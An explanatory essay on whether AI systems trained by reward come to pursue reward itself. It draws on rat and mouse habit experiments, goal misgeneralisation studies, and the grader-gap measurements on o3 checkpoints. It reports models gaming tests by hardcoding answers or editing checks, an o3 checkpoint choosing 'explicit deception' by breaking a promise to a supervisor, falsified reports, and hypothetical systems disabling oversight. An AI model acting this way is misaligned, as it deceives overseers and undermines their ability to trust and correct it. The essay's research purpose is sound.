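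*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* offers a way to organise this dispute by treating a network as a collection of patterns of computation that gain or lose influence according to the behaviour they cause. Its example is a coding assistant whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model. An assistant that wanted reward would do very well in this training. So would an assistant that wanted to fill the distant future with paperclips, if it saw that a high score now would get it released with its aim intact. An assistant with a mix of narrow drives, such as passing the tests and scoring well with the reward model, could do equally well without thinking about reward.

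All of these assistants might write the same code during training, so *The behavioral selection model* uses other influences to decide between them. These include the habits a language model brings from imitating human text, the simplicity of a single goal, and the time a system saves by not reasoning about its goals. The paper also argues that training is unlikely to produce the best-scoring behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without some forms of reward hacking that would have raised their scores, because they never happened to try them.

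The differences appear after training. According to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an assistant that wants long-run power may disable its oversight systems once it can, whereas one with a patchwork of drives is unlikely to carry out a plan so unlike its behaviour in training. The model leaves out what a system might come to want by reflecting on its own aims, which, according to the follow-up, could matter more than selection.

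#### When selection might favour thinking about reward

A network could in principle memorise a good action for every situation in its training without ever representing reward. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when training would instead favour explicit reasoning about the grader. On each attempt at a task, the simulated system either reasons about what will earn reward or relies on a skill specific to that task. Whichever approach scores better becomes more common, and the system also gets better at the approach it uses more. Improvement on one task partly carries over to similar tasks.

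When a system trains on a single task, reasoning about reward takes over if it starts with a large enough advantage, or if the system learns to do it well quickly enough. Adding tasks favours it further, because every task can strengthen this general habit, while a specialised skill gets little practice outside its own task. In the simulations, a system that was initially less likely to reason about reward needed a wider range of tasks before that reasoning took over, but it always did when the range was wide enough.

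This result depends on favourable assumptions. The simulations assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specialised skills do. *Physics of RL* calls several of its own assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. Even so, the model identifies a condition, training on many tasks, that Turner's rubbish-collecting robot does not meet because it has only one job. A language model may practise thousands. Turner himself noted in 2022 that a broad range of tasks might reinforce thoughts about reward, because reward would be the only thing the tasks had in common.

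### Reward hacking

By 2025 language models were often gaming their tests. In one common form, a model asked to write a working function would instead write code that returned the answers the tests expected. People asked Turner whether this behaviour had refuted his view.

Turner replied that people were using "reward hacking" for two different things. One is satisfying the specification in an unintended way, as a model does when it hardcodes the answers. The other is optimising reward for its own sake, which would lead a model to do something like overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number. His essay was about the second, and he thought developers had seen almost entirely the first. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which a model could alter its own reward function but did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

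Turner was right that gaming a test doesn't establish a desire for reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned always to mark difficult tests as ones to skip. The model could do this from a narrow habit, just as Skinner's child could whine without scheming. But the Anthropic result supports Turner less than he suggests, because a model might care a great deal about its grader's approval and never think of rewriting the grader's code. Turner acknowledged that there were no good data on this kind of motive.

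Turner also gave up his earlier argument that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in training, when it would not yet know what reward was. That argument is plausible for a robot that starts with an untrained network. But before a language model receives its first reward, it has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, including many stories in which clever AI systems try to maximise their reward. Reinforcement can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce one unless someone deliberately tries to.

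### What would count against the view

High scores would not count against Turner's view, because a model can earn them through habit. Mentions of reward in a model's written reasoning would not settle the question either. If a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", the phrase might mean only "to do well", or it might repeat the way people write about AI.

A better test is to change what earns reward, let the model learn of the change, and see what it does before any further training. The blogger Nostalgebraist, in *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, distinguishes reflexes instilled by reward from flexible pursuit of reward. Flexible pursuit changes with the evidence, as the recurrent network's behaviour does after the levers switch, while a reflex persists even when new evidence removes its point. Nostalgebraist counts chatbots' verbal tics as reflexes,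 along with some bad coding habits, since a model may agree that the user dislikes a habit and still continue it. Højmark and colleagues ran a similar test on language models by altering their beliefs about what graders reward, and found that one model sided with the grader more as its reinforcement learning went on.

In 2025, Turner set out what he would accept as a refutation of his prediction. Researchers would have to find a system that, more than 70% of the time and across many kinds of task, chose a higher reward signal over completing the task. The tendency would have to come from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that told the system to maximise reward. The system would also have to try to influence the signal, by tampering with it or deceiving whatever assigns it.

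The last condition makes the prediction harder to refute than the original claim. Under his 2022 definition, a system that reliably gave up the task for the sake of the reward counted as a reward optimizer whether or not it interfered with the signal. A model that gave its user a worse answer because it believed the grader preferred that answer, and switched when its belief changed, could meet the old definition but not the new one. If it did this across many tasks, that would be strong evidence against the 2022 forecast that reward won't be a trained system's main goal. It would not contradict the REINFORCE calculation, since the same update that strengthens a blind preference for A can also strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants.

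## Whether trained animals act for a goal

Højmark and colleagues changed what language models believed about their graders and checked whether the models' behaviour changed. Psychologists have long run a comparable test on rats, because a rat that presses a lever to get food and a rat that presses it out of habit can look the same throughout training. Thorndike and Skinner both explained trained behaviour without assuming that the animal was aiming at any outcome.

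### Action and habit

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, call behaviour goal-directed when it comes from a belief that an act causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome. This gives experimenters two criteria. The act must depend on the animal's knowledge that it produces the outcome, and on the outcome's current value to the animal. A habit meets neither criterion, because the sight of the lever or the box triggers the press regardless of its outcome.

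Ordinary training cannot show whether a rat presses to get pellets or out of habit. Both kinds of rat press more often as they earn more pellets, and both eventually give up if the pellets stop coming. The first gives up because it has found out that pressing no longer works, and the second because an unrewarded habit weakens.

In outcome devaluation, experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food less valuable to it and test whether it presses less. They remove the lever, let the rat eat some of the pellets it used to earn, and then inject it with lithium chloride to make it ill. After several such pairings, the rat refuses the pellets. When the lever is returned, a rat that pressed to get the pellets should press less, while a rat that pressed out of habit should press as before, because its presses have never led to anything bad.

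The lever must deliver nothing during this test, because a rat pressing out of habit could otherwise learn to press less when it receives the food it now dislikes. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as other rats while the levers gave nothing, but less than the others once pressing brought pellets again. With only the rewarded test, an experimenter would have mistaken these habits for goal-directed action.

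To pass the unrewarded test, a rat has to combine two things it learned at different times: that pressing brings the pellets, and that the pellets are now nasty. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, suggest that this ability to combine existing knowledge with new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour.

### The first successful test

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used two foods to rule out simpler explanations. Hungry rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and got the other kind free. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill and had eaten both foods, but they differed in whether pressing the lever had produced the food they were now averse to.

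Adams and Dickinson found in two experiments that, when no food was available, rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed the lever less than rats with an aversion to the other food. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and alternately within each session in the other. When the rats could later earn food again, their behaviour confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong. Other researchers have since found the same effect in monkeys and people.

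Longer training can remove the effect. In 1982 Adams reported that devaluing a food made rats press less for it if they had already made 100 rewarded presses, but not if they had made 500.

### Why the schedule matters

Earlier attempts to show a devaluation effect in lever-pressing rats had all failed, and Perez and Dickinson point out that all of those attempts used interval schedules. On an interval schedule, a new pellet becomes available only after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing a pellet. If researchers had kept to interval schedules, they would have had good evidence that Thorndike was right about rats in general.

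In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules directly. In one comparison they matched the groups on how likely a press was to earn a pellet, and in another on the number of pellets earned per minute. In both, devaluation reduced pressing in the ratio-trained rats but not in the interval-trained ones, so the amount of reward could not explain the difference.

What does differ is how much a rat gains by pressing faster. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of pellets per minute, then

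ratio schedule: Y = nB

interval schedule: Y = B / (tB + a)

where n is the chance that a press pays, t is the average interval in minutes, and a is a constant that depends on the conditions of the experiment. If one press in twenty pays, a rat that speeds up from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles its earnings from one pellet a minute to two. On a one-minute interval schedule with a = 1, the same extra effort raises its earnings only from 0.95 pellets a minute to 0.98.

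Dickinson proposed in 1985 that animals learn what an act produces by experiencing the correlation between how much they do and how much they get. Interval schedules give them little of this experience. Long training can also limit it, because a practised rat presses the lever so steadily that it seldom finds out what happens when it presses less. He concluded that "the same activity can be either an action or a habit," depending on the training.

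A later experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson fits this theory. Rats that could choose between a lever for grain pellets and a lever for sugar solution stayed sensitive to devaluation, even though both levers delivered rewards on interval schedules. Rats trained with a single lever on the same kind of schedule did not. When a rat switches between two levers, it goes without one reward while working for the other, so it keeps experiencing the correlation between pressing a lever and getting its reward.

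Long training does not always produce a habit. The psychologist Mark Bouton's *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes an experiment in which his laboratory trained rats to press a lever during a thirty-second tone, the only time when pressing could earn food. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the food was devalued, although about 360 rewarded presses can be enough to create a habit when no tone is used. But only half of the tones had brought any food. When every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit did form.

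Correlation doesn't easily explain this, since food followed pressing at least as closely in the rats that formed the habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. His explanation doesn't fit every result either. When the signal was the lever itself sliding into the box, rats formed habits whether or not every trial brought food, perhaps because the lever was more noticeable than the tone.

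### Mice that press at a loss

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, kept the schedule the same and varied only the length of training. They held each mouse's head still so that later researchers could watch individual brain cells as a habit formed. The mice learned to press a lever for a chocolate- or vanilla-flavoured drink, then spent a day on an interval schedule averaging 15 seconds before moving to one averaging 30 seconds. One group spent two days on the 30-second schedule and the other spent seven.

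Before each test, a mouse had 45 minutes to drink as much as it liked of one flavour, either the one it had worked for or the other. It then had ten minutes with the levers, but pressing them earned no reward. Of the 27 mice, those with two days' training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. Those with seven days' training showed no reliable difference. Because the mice were equally full either way, general satiety doesn't explain the result.

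The researchers then had the drink arrive by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the timer, so a mouse got the most drinks by leaving the lever alone. The briefly trained mice cut back, while the overtrained mice kept pressing and got fewer drinks. The overtrained mice also pressed more than the others in an unrewarded test the next day. This result is harder than the devaluation result to reconcile with the idea that an overtrained mouse presses to get the drink, because the drink had not lost its value and pressing delayed it.

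Overtrained mice kept the ability to act on what they knew. In an experiment with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, during the tests. Overtrained mice with the region silenced pressed less for the devalued flavour and cut back when pressing delayed the drink, much like mice with two days' training.

### Habits that turn back into actions

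A change of surroundings can have a similar effect without any interference with the brain. Bouton's laboratory gave rats a little training in one box, then enough further training in a second box to make the pressing habitual. It then gave the rats an aversion to the food in both boxes. The aversion reduced pressing in the first box but not in the second. In a related experiment, similarly trained rats also pressed less for the devalued food in a third box, where they had never pressed before.

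Overtrained rats normally ignored devaluation, but they also responded to it if they had an unexpected half-hour meal of a different food just before the test. Bouton infers that a habit suppresses the animal's knowledge of what its act produces without erasing it, and that the suppression is tied to the place where the habit formed. This conflicts with Perez and Dickinson's 2019 model, which he reads as assuming that habit learning erases that knowledge. The rats in the third box are strong evidence for Bouton's view, because they could not have relearned there what pressing produced.

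A rat can press a lever out of habit in one room and for food in another, even with the same training, so a single test in a familiar box can give the wrong impression of what an animal will do elsewhere.

### Other reasons for ignoring devaluation

Psychologists usually treat insensitivity to devaluation as a sign of habit, but it can also appear before an animal has had time to form one. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) reports tests of rats after different numbers of daily sessions on an interval schedule. Devaluation had no reliable effect in eleven rats tested after 2 sessions or in eleven others tested after 8. In ten rats, it had a clear effect after 16 sessions but no reliable effect after 31.

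The early insensitivity to devaluation probably wasn't habit. When rats were offered an unfamiliar lever beside the trained one after 2 sessions, they pressed both without a reliable preference, as if still exploring. After 31 sessions, they pressed almost only the trained lever. Iguchi and colleagues used an albino strain that may learn slowly, and other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after much less training. The groups were also small, so the absence of a reliable difference is weak evidence that devaluation had no effect. Still, the experiment gives a good reason not to conclude from one failed devaluation test that an act is habitual.

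An animal may also keep working for a food because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained sixteen thirsty rats to perform two acts in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sucrose drink. Half of the rats had an injection that made them ill immediately after the drink, and the others had the injection six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately did less of the second act, which came just before the drink, than the others did, but no less of the first.

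In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sucrose again after the illness did cut back on the first act. The illness therefore reduced an act some way removed from the reward only once the rats had tasted the sucrose and found that it had become unpleasant. Similarly, *motivational control after extended instrumental training* found that rats that were no longer hungry kept pressing for pellets as hard as hungry ones, unless they had already eaten those pellets when they weren't hungry.

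### The failure to train habits into people

Researchers have found it surprisingly difficult to show in a laboratory that practice turns people's actions into habits. A 2009 study by Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues seemed to show this. People pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had practiced for three days kept pressing for the unwanted snack more than those who had practiced for one.

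de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to produce such an effect, including two that repeated Tricomi's task, and all five failed. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the wrist on the same side. Some had 6 practice trials and others 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students so. If practice had created a habit, the students with more of it should have kept pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist more often, but they didn't.

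These failures don't show that people lack habits. Ninety-nine trials in one sitting is very little compared with years of locking the same front door, and people can adjust quickly when told that the shock has gone. Bouton suggests instead that training did produce habits, but some feature of the procedure switched them back to goal-directed actions. That could be right, but until someone identifies the feature, the theory could be defended this way against almost any negative result.

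More recent work is mixed. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* used a phone game instead of a laboratory task, and found that longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged players tended to stay goal-directed despite having more practice and more rewards, so repetition was evidently not the only influence. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) did not detect habits with the other standard test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward.

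De Wit and colleagues also point out that the devaluation test alone cannot show whether a person who keeps responding for something worthless has an unusually strong habit or an unusually weak ability to act on goals. This ambiguity affects work on compulsive disorders.

### The animal's goal and the trainer's

Adams and Dickinson's rats are a counterexample to the claim that reinforcement always works without represented goals. Their presses had only ever produced food they liked, so a bond between lever and press should have been as strong as before. But they pressed less because of something they had learned about the food while the lever was away. Skinner's followers can still trace this to past consequences, but those consequences now affect the behaviour through what the rat expects pressing to bring. Devaluing the food can distinguish a rat like this from one pressing out of habit,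 which Larry Wright's two conditions for purpose could not do.

The overtrained mice show that reinforcement does not always produce behaviour aimed at a goal. They had the same lever and the same drink as the briefly trained mice, yet they kept pressing even when it meant getting fewer drinks. Knowing which reward a trainer used is therefore not enough to tell whether the animal is acting for it, because that also depends on the schedule, the length of training and where the animal is tested.

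Even when a rat presses a lever to get food, its desire for food comes from hunger it had before training. Training taught it a way to eat. The experimenter had a different goal, which was to produce lever presses to study.

A dog that sits to get a biscuit may stop sitting once it has had enough, though its owner still wants it to sit. An owner who wants the dog to sit at every kerb may therefore do better to train a habit, even though the dog would then sit without acting for a goal.

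## What AI systems trained by reward come to pursue

Researchers can test what a trained program pursues by moving whatever used to earn it reward and seeing where the program goes. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using a simple video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the program got a reward of 10 for touching it and no other reward. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the program still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

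Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a trained system still acts capably in a new setting but earns little reward because it appears to pursue a different goal. A program that keeps falling into lava in new CoinRun levels has instead lost some of its ability. Goal misgeneralisation also differs from reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flawed reward, as the CoastRunners boat did when it scored highly because the score was a poor measure of racing. In CoinRun, the program missed out on the reward even though the reward function matched the intended objective exactly.

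### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

During training, running to the right earned the same reward as going for the coin. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and reported that a program trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

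The program's success rate alone would have been misleading, because a player running to the right hits many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a program trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline program got it in 55.50%, and the small difference could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the program was heading for the end wall or simply moving right. They made the wall permeable, and all 114 times the program reached it, it went through and kept going. Training had also produced a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them. The same reward function had therefore produced a policy that favoured moving right and a critic that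 favoured the wall, and neither favoured the coin.

In another of their experiments, a program was trained with rewards for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem instead, and the program went to the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the training rewards did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, even though the designer knew which one was intended.

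It is less clear that the CoinRun program had learned a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness by behaviour. They compare how probable a path would be if the program were heading for some goal with how probable it would be if the program were following an arbitrary rule for each position. In a small grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and got lost when it started elsewhere. The calculation distinguishes behaviour that looks purposeful from behaviour that looks aimless, but a program can look purposeful without representing an outcome. The CoinRun program could have behaved as it did with only a tendency to move right and jump over things.

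### Plans inside a network

Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it represents outcomes. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did so with a program that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. The program's training was model-free, meaning that nobody had given it a component for predicting the effects of its moves.

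The researchers count a program as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. They first trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the board, a probe used 32 numbers from the network's memory to predict whether the program would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that were given only the board, which suggests that the network itself had computed this information.

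The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive rounds of computation, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles a short route appeared first, and a longer one replaced it when the short one was blocked. When the researchers made the program stand still for five steps before its first move, the decoded plans became more accurate.

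A network could contain such predictions without using them, so Bush and colleagues tested whether altering the predictions changed what the program did. They built levels with a short route, which the program normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's memory to mark the short route as squares the program would never enter, and added a nudge towards the long route. When they made this change in the network's third layer, the program solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% after random changes of similar size. In levels where a box could take either route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. Changes to the first layer redirected boxes in only 56.2% of attempts.

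This is good evidence that model-free reinforcement can produce a system that represents outcomes and acts to bring them about. It also resolves a doubt that remains after CoinRun, because changing the represented plan changed the behaviour. But the plans were about boxes and targets. Bush and colleagues did not look for a representation of reward, and in Sokoban solving the puzzle and earning the reward coincide. They also found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

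### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, whatever its design or training, must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. This model approximates the probability that each action leads from one state to another.

The proof applies to an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which every state can be reached from every other and the probabilities never change. The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal can be a series of up to n subgoals, such as picking up a part, fitting it and testing the machine, or a choice between two such series. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Under these conditions, anyone who can observe the agent's choices can recover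 each probability P as an estimate P̂ with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an action that works half the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.24 of the truth if the agent can handle a series of 11 subgoals, and within 0.024 if it can handle 1,001. Agents that can carry out longer plans must therefore have more accurate models.

To recover the model, one offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and sees which it pursues. For example, one might ask it to make a faulty switch work either at most 60 times in 100 tries or more than 60 times. A competent agent pursues the likelier result, so varying the threshold shows roughly how often the agent expects the switch to work. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on agents in an environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at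 some goals, which violated the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models still had a low average error.

The theorem does not apply to agents that aim only at the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can be optimal even if its choices contain no information about the probabilities, so the theorem does not show that every successful program has a world model. For other agents, it shows only that the policy contains this information. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that an agent uses it to plan.

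The theorem concerns agents that are given their goals, so it reveals little about what a trained agent will pursue. An agent could use the same knowledge of a level to get the coin or to reach the right-hand side. The theorem is still relevant to reward-seeking, because a grader can be part of the environment. If an agent met the theorem's conditions in an environment where it could observe the grader's verdicts, it would have to encode how its actions affected them. It could then use that knowledge if influencing the verdicts became one of its goals.

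### Goals that come from the prompt

Language models usually receive their task in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move to a goal square in grids drawn as text. They tested its behaviour and then, like the Sokoban researchers, trained probes on its internal activity.

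Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference to the model's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, the key was unnecessary, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned a general association between keys and progress in games. Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar in a program that earned reward only for opening chests. After training where keys were scarce, the program went out of its way to collect every key when they were plentiful, although half were useless.

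The probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activity, placing the goal less than two squares from its true position on average. About 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were, on average, right on this decoded map, so many of the model's errors may have come from a poor map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Before the model began its written reasoning, another probe predicted all of its first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

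The evidence that the decoded representations play a causal role in the model's behaviour is weaker than in Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues found that editing the model's activity in a single layer did not change its moves. They found an effect only when they edited all the layers at once, at particular points in the text, and they leave the causal link as an open problem.

In this experiment, the goal came from the prompt. Earlier training had given the model the useful ability to adopt a stated goal, along with a tendency to get distracted by keys. The experiment doesn't show what a model will do if training has also taught it to satisfy a grader whose criteria differ from what the person giving the instructions wants.

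### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that tries to do what its developers intend and a model that tries to please its grader behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) introduces a way to tell the two apart. The paper defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

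An obvious way to test whether a model pursues reward is to mention a grader in the prompt. In one such test, a late version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data suggesting that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. But a model may disbelieve the prompt, or recognise that it is being tested and adjust its behaviour. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user preferred.

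The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents. About 4,600 of them, including news articles, style guides and academic papers, described the preferences of one party. One was a transcript of a staff meeting in which OpenAI's chief executive calls double quotation marks in computer code a commitment. The preferences mostly concerned trivial matters of style like this, with no right answer. The documents described what people or graders preferred but never showed an AI model following those preferences, so a model could not change its style just by copying an example.

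Describing only the grader's preference was not enough. A model that learns that the grader likes double quotes may conclude that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake. The researchers saw this happen with a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading that European law required a certain style, the model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and adopted the style.

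They therefore set the grader against another party and trained two copies of each model. In the first copy's documents, the grader G prefers some feature f, such as double quotes, and the other party D prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. In the plain form that Højmark and colleagues give in their summary, the measure is

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

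If the first copy used double quotes in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points. If neither party influenced the model, both copies would use double quotes equally often and the gap would be zero. If the model followed the other party, the gap would be negative.

To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, then tested whether the gaps would identify each model. The gaps identified all three on short programming problems. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, because the extra training had only partly reversed the original model's lean in that direction. The measure therefore tracked the change better than the final ranking.

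### The o3 results

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four checkpoints of o3, saved by OpenAI at different points in a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at improving the model's abilities. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, though the increase was clear in only two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two. Gaps between the other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

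They then replaced the matters of style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but could finish its work only with that tool. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks no matter what, and that OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition.

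| Checkpoint of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it read the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The main effect came from the belief that the grader valued honesty. In that condition the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished, so even the honest copy was following the grader against its developer. In one run, a copy of the late checkpoint with the opposite beliefs recalled that the leadership treated lying as a failure, worked out that the tests would fail if it kept its word, and decided to promise and then edit the file. It described this in its reasoning as "explicit deception". The researchers chose that run because it was striking, but they found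 the same pattern in a second task, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

A further test used two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding problems with flawed checks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap on a matter of style was 86 points for the model based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 without this training. For the model based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the first model seems to have learned something more general than that trick. Kimi's smaller change fits Redwood's impression that it had internalized the lesson less strongly, though documents about OpenAI's leadership may also have been less relevant to it.

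The late checkpoint gave up what its developers wanted for what it predicted would be rewarded, which was unlikely according to Turner's 2022 forecast. But none of the o3 checkpoints had received the safety training that OpenAI added before release, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. They also come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents had little effect on it.

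Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently according to how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. Højmark and colleagues count this as evidence that the model is aware of graders, which is weaker than a direct measurement of reward-seeking. The finding still makes it harder to dismiss the o3 result as peculiar to one company's training.

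### A comparison with the devalued pellet

The experiment works much like outcome devaluation, in which a psychologist changes what a rat knows about the food while the lever is absent. Højmark and colleagues likewise changed what a model believed about the grader without using the test tasks. Neither test includes further reinforcement, so behaviour that depended only on past rewards should stay the same. The controls are also similar, since Adams and Dickinson's rats had all eaten both foods and had all been ill, and both copies of a model had read about the preferences of both parties.

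However, the two tests change different things. Devaluation makes the rat stop wanting the food, though it still knows how to get it. The invented documents change the model's belief about how to get approval, without changing any desire for approval it may have. A closer equivalent to the documents would be to let a rat learn, without pressing anything, that the food now comes from the other lever.

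The grader test cannot show why a model seeks approval. The model might value approval for itself, or it might have some other aim and please the grader to avoid having that aim trained away. Both kinds of model would follow the grader's supposed preference, and Højmark and colleagues say that their definition does not distinguish between them. Similarly, a rat that works for tokens it can exchange for food would follow the tokens to another lever whether it liked the tokens themselves or only the food. A psychologist could feed the rat until it was full and see whether it still wanted tokens. To do the same with a language model, researchers would have to make the grader's approval useless for any other purpose and know that the model believed it was useless.

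The difference could matter once graders lose their power over a model. A model that pleases them only to protect another aim would then have no reason to continue, while one that values approval for itself might keep seeking it or try to take control of the process that grants it. The tests on o3 don't provide a basis for predicting which would happen.

Bouton's rats pressed a lever out of habit in one box and to get food in another, and reward-seeking in models may depend just as much on the setting. A model might be helpful out of habit in conversation but reason about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations.

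### The same rewards under different instructions

The effect of a reward can also depend on what the model has been told. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. In another version of the training, the instructions presented cheating as acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved much less in other situations.

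Both versions of the training rewarded the same behaviour, but they produced models with different dispositions. A plausible explanation is the difference in instructions. If the instructions imply that the model should solve the problem honestly, cheating is also disobedience, and rewarding it may strengthen a general readiness to go against what developers want. If the instructions allow cheating, the same act is consistent with following them. Researchers call this use of permissive instructions inoculation prompting. The result makes it harder to infer a system's goals from its reward function alone.

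The remedy may also be less complete than it looks. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common interventions of this kind can hide the misbehaviour until a trigger appears in the context. A model may then pass an ordinary safety test that lacks the trigger.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's Ukrainian report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

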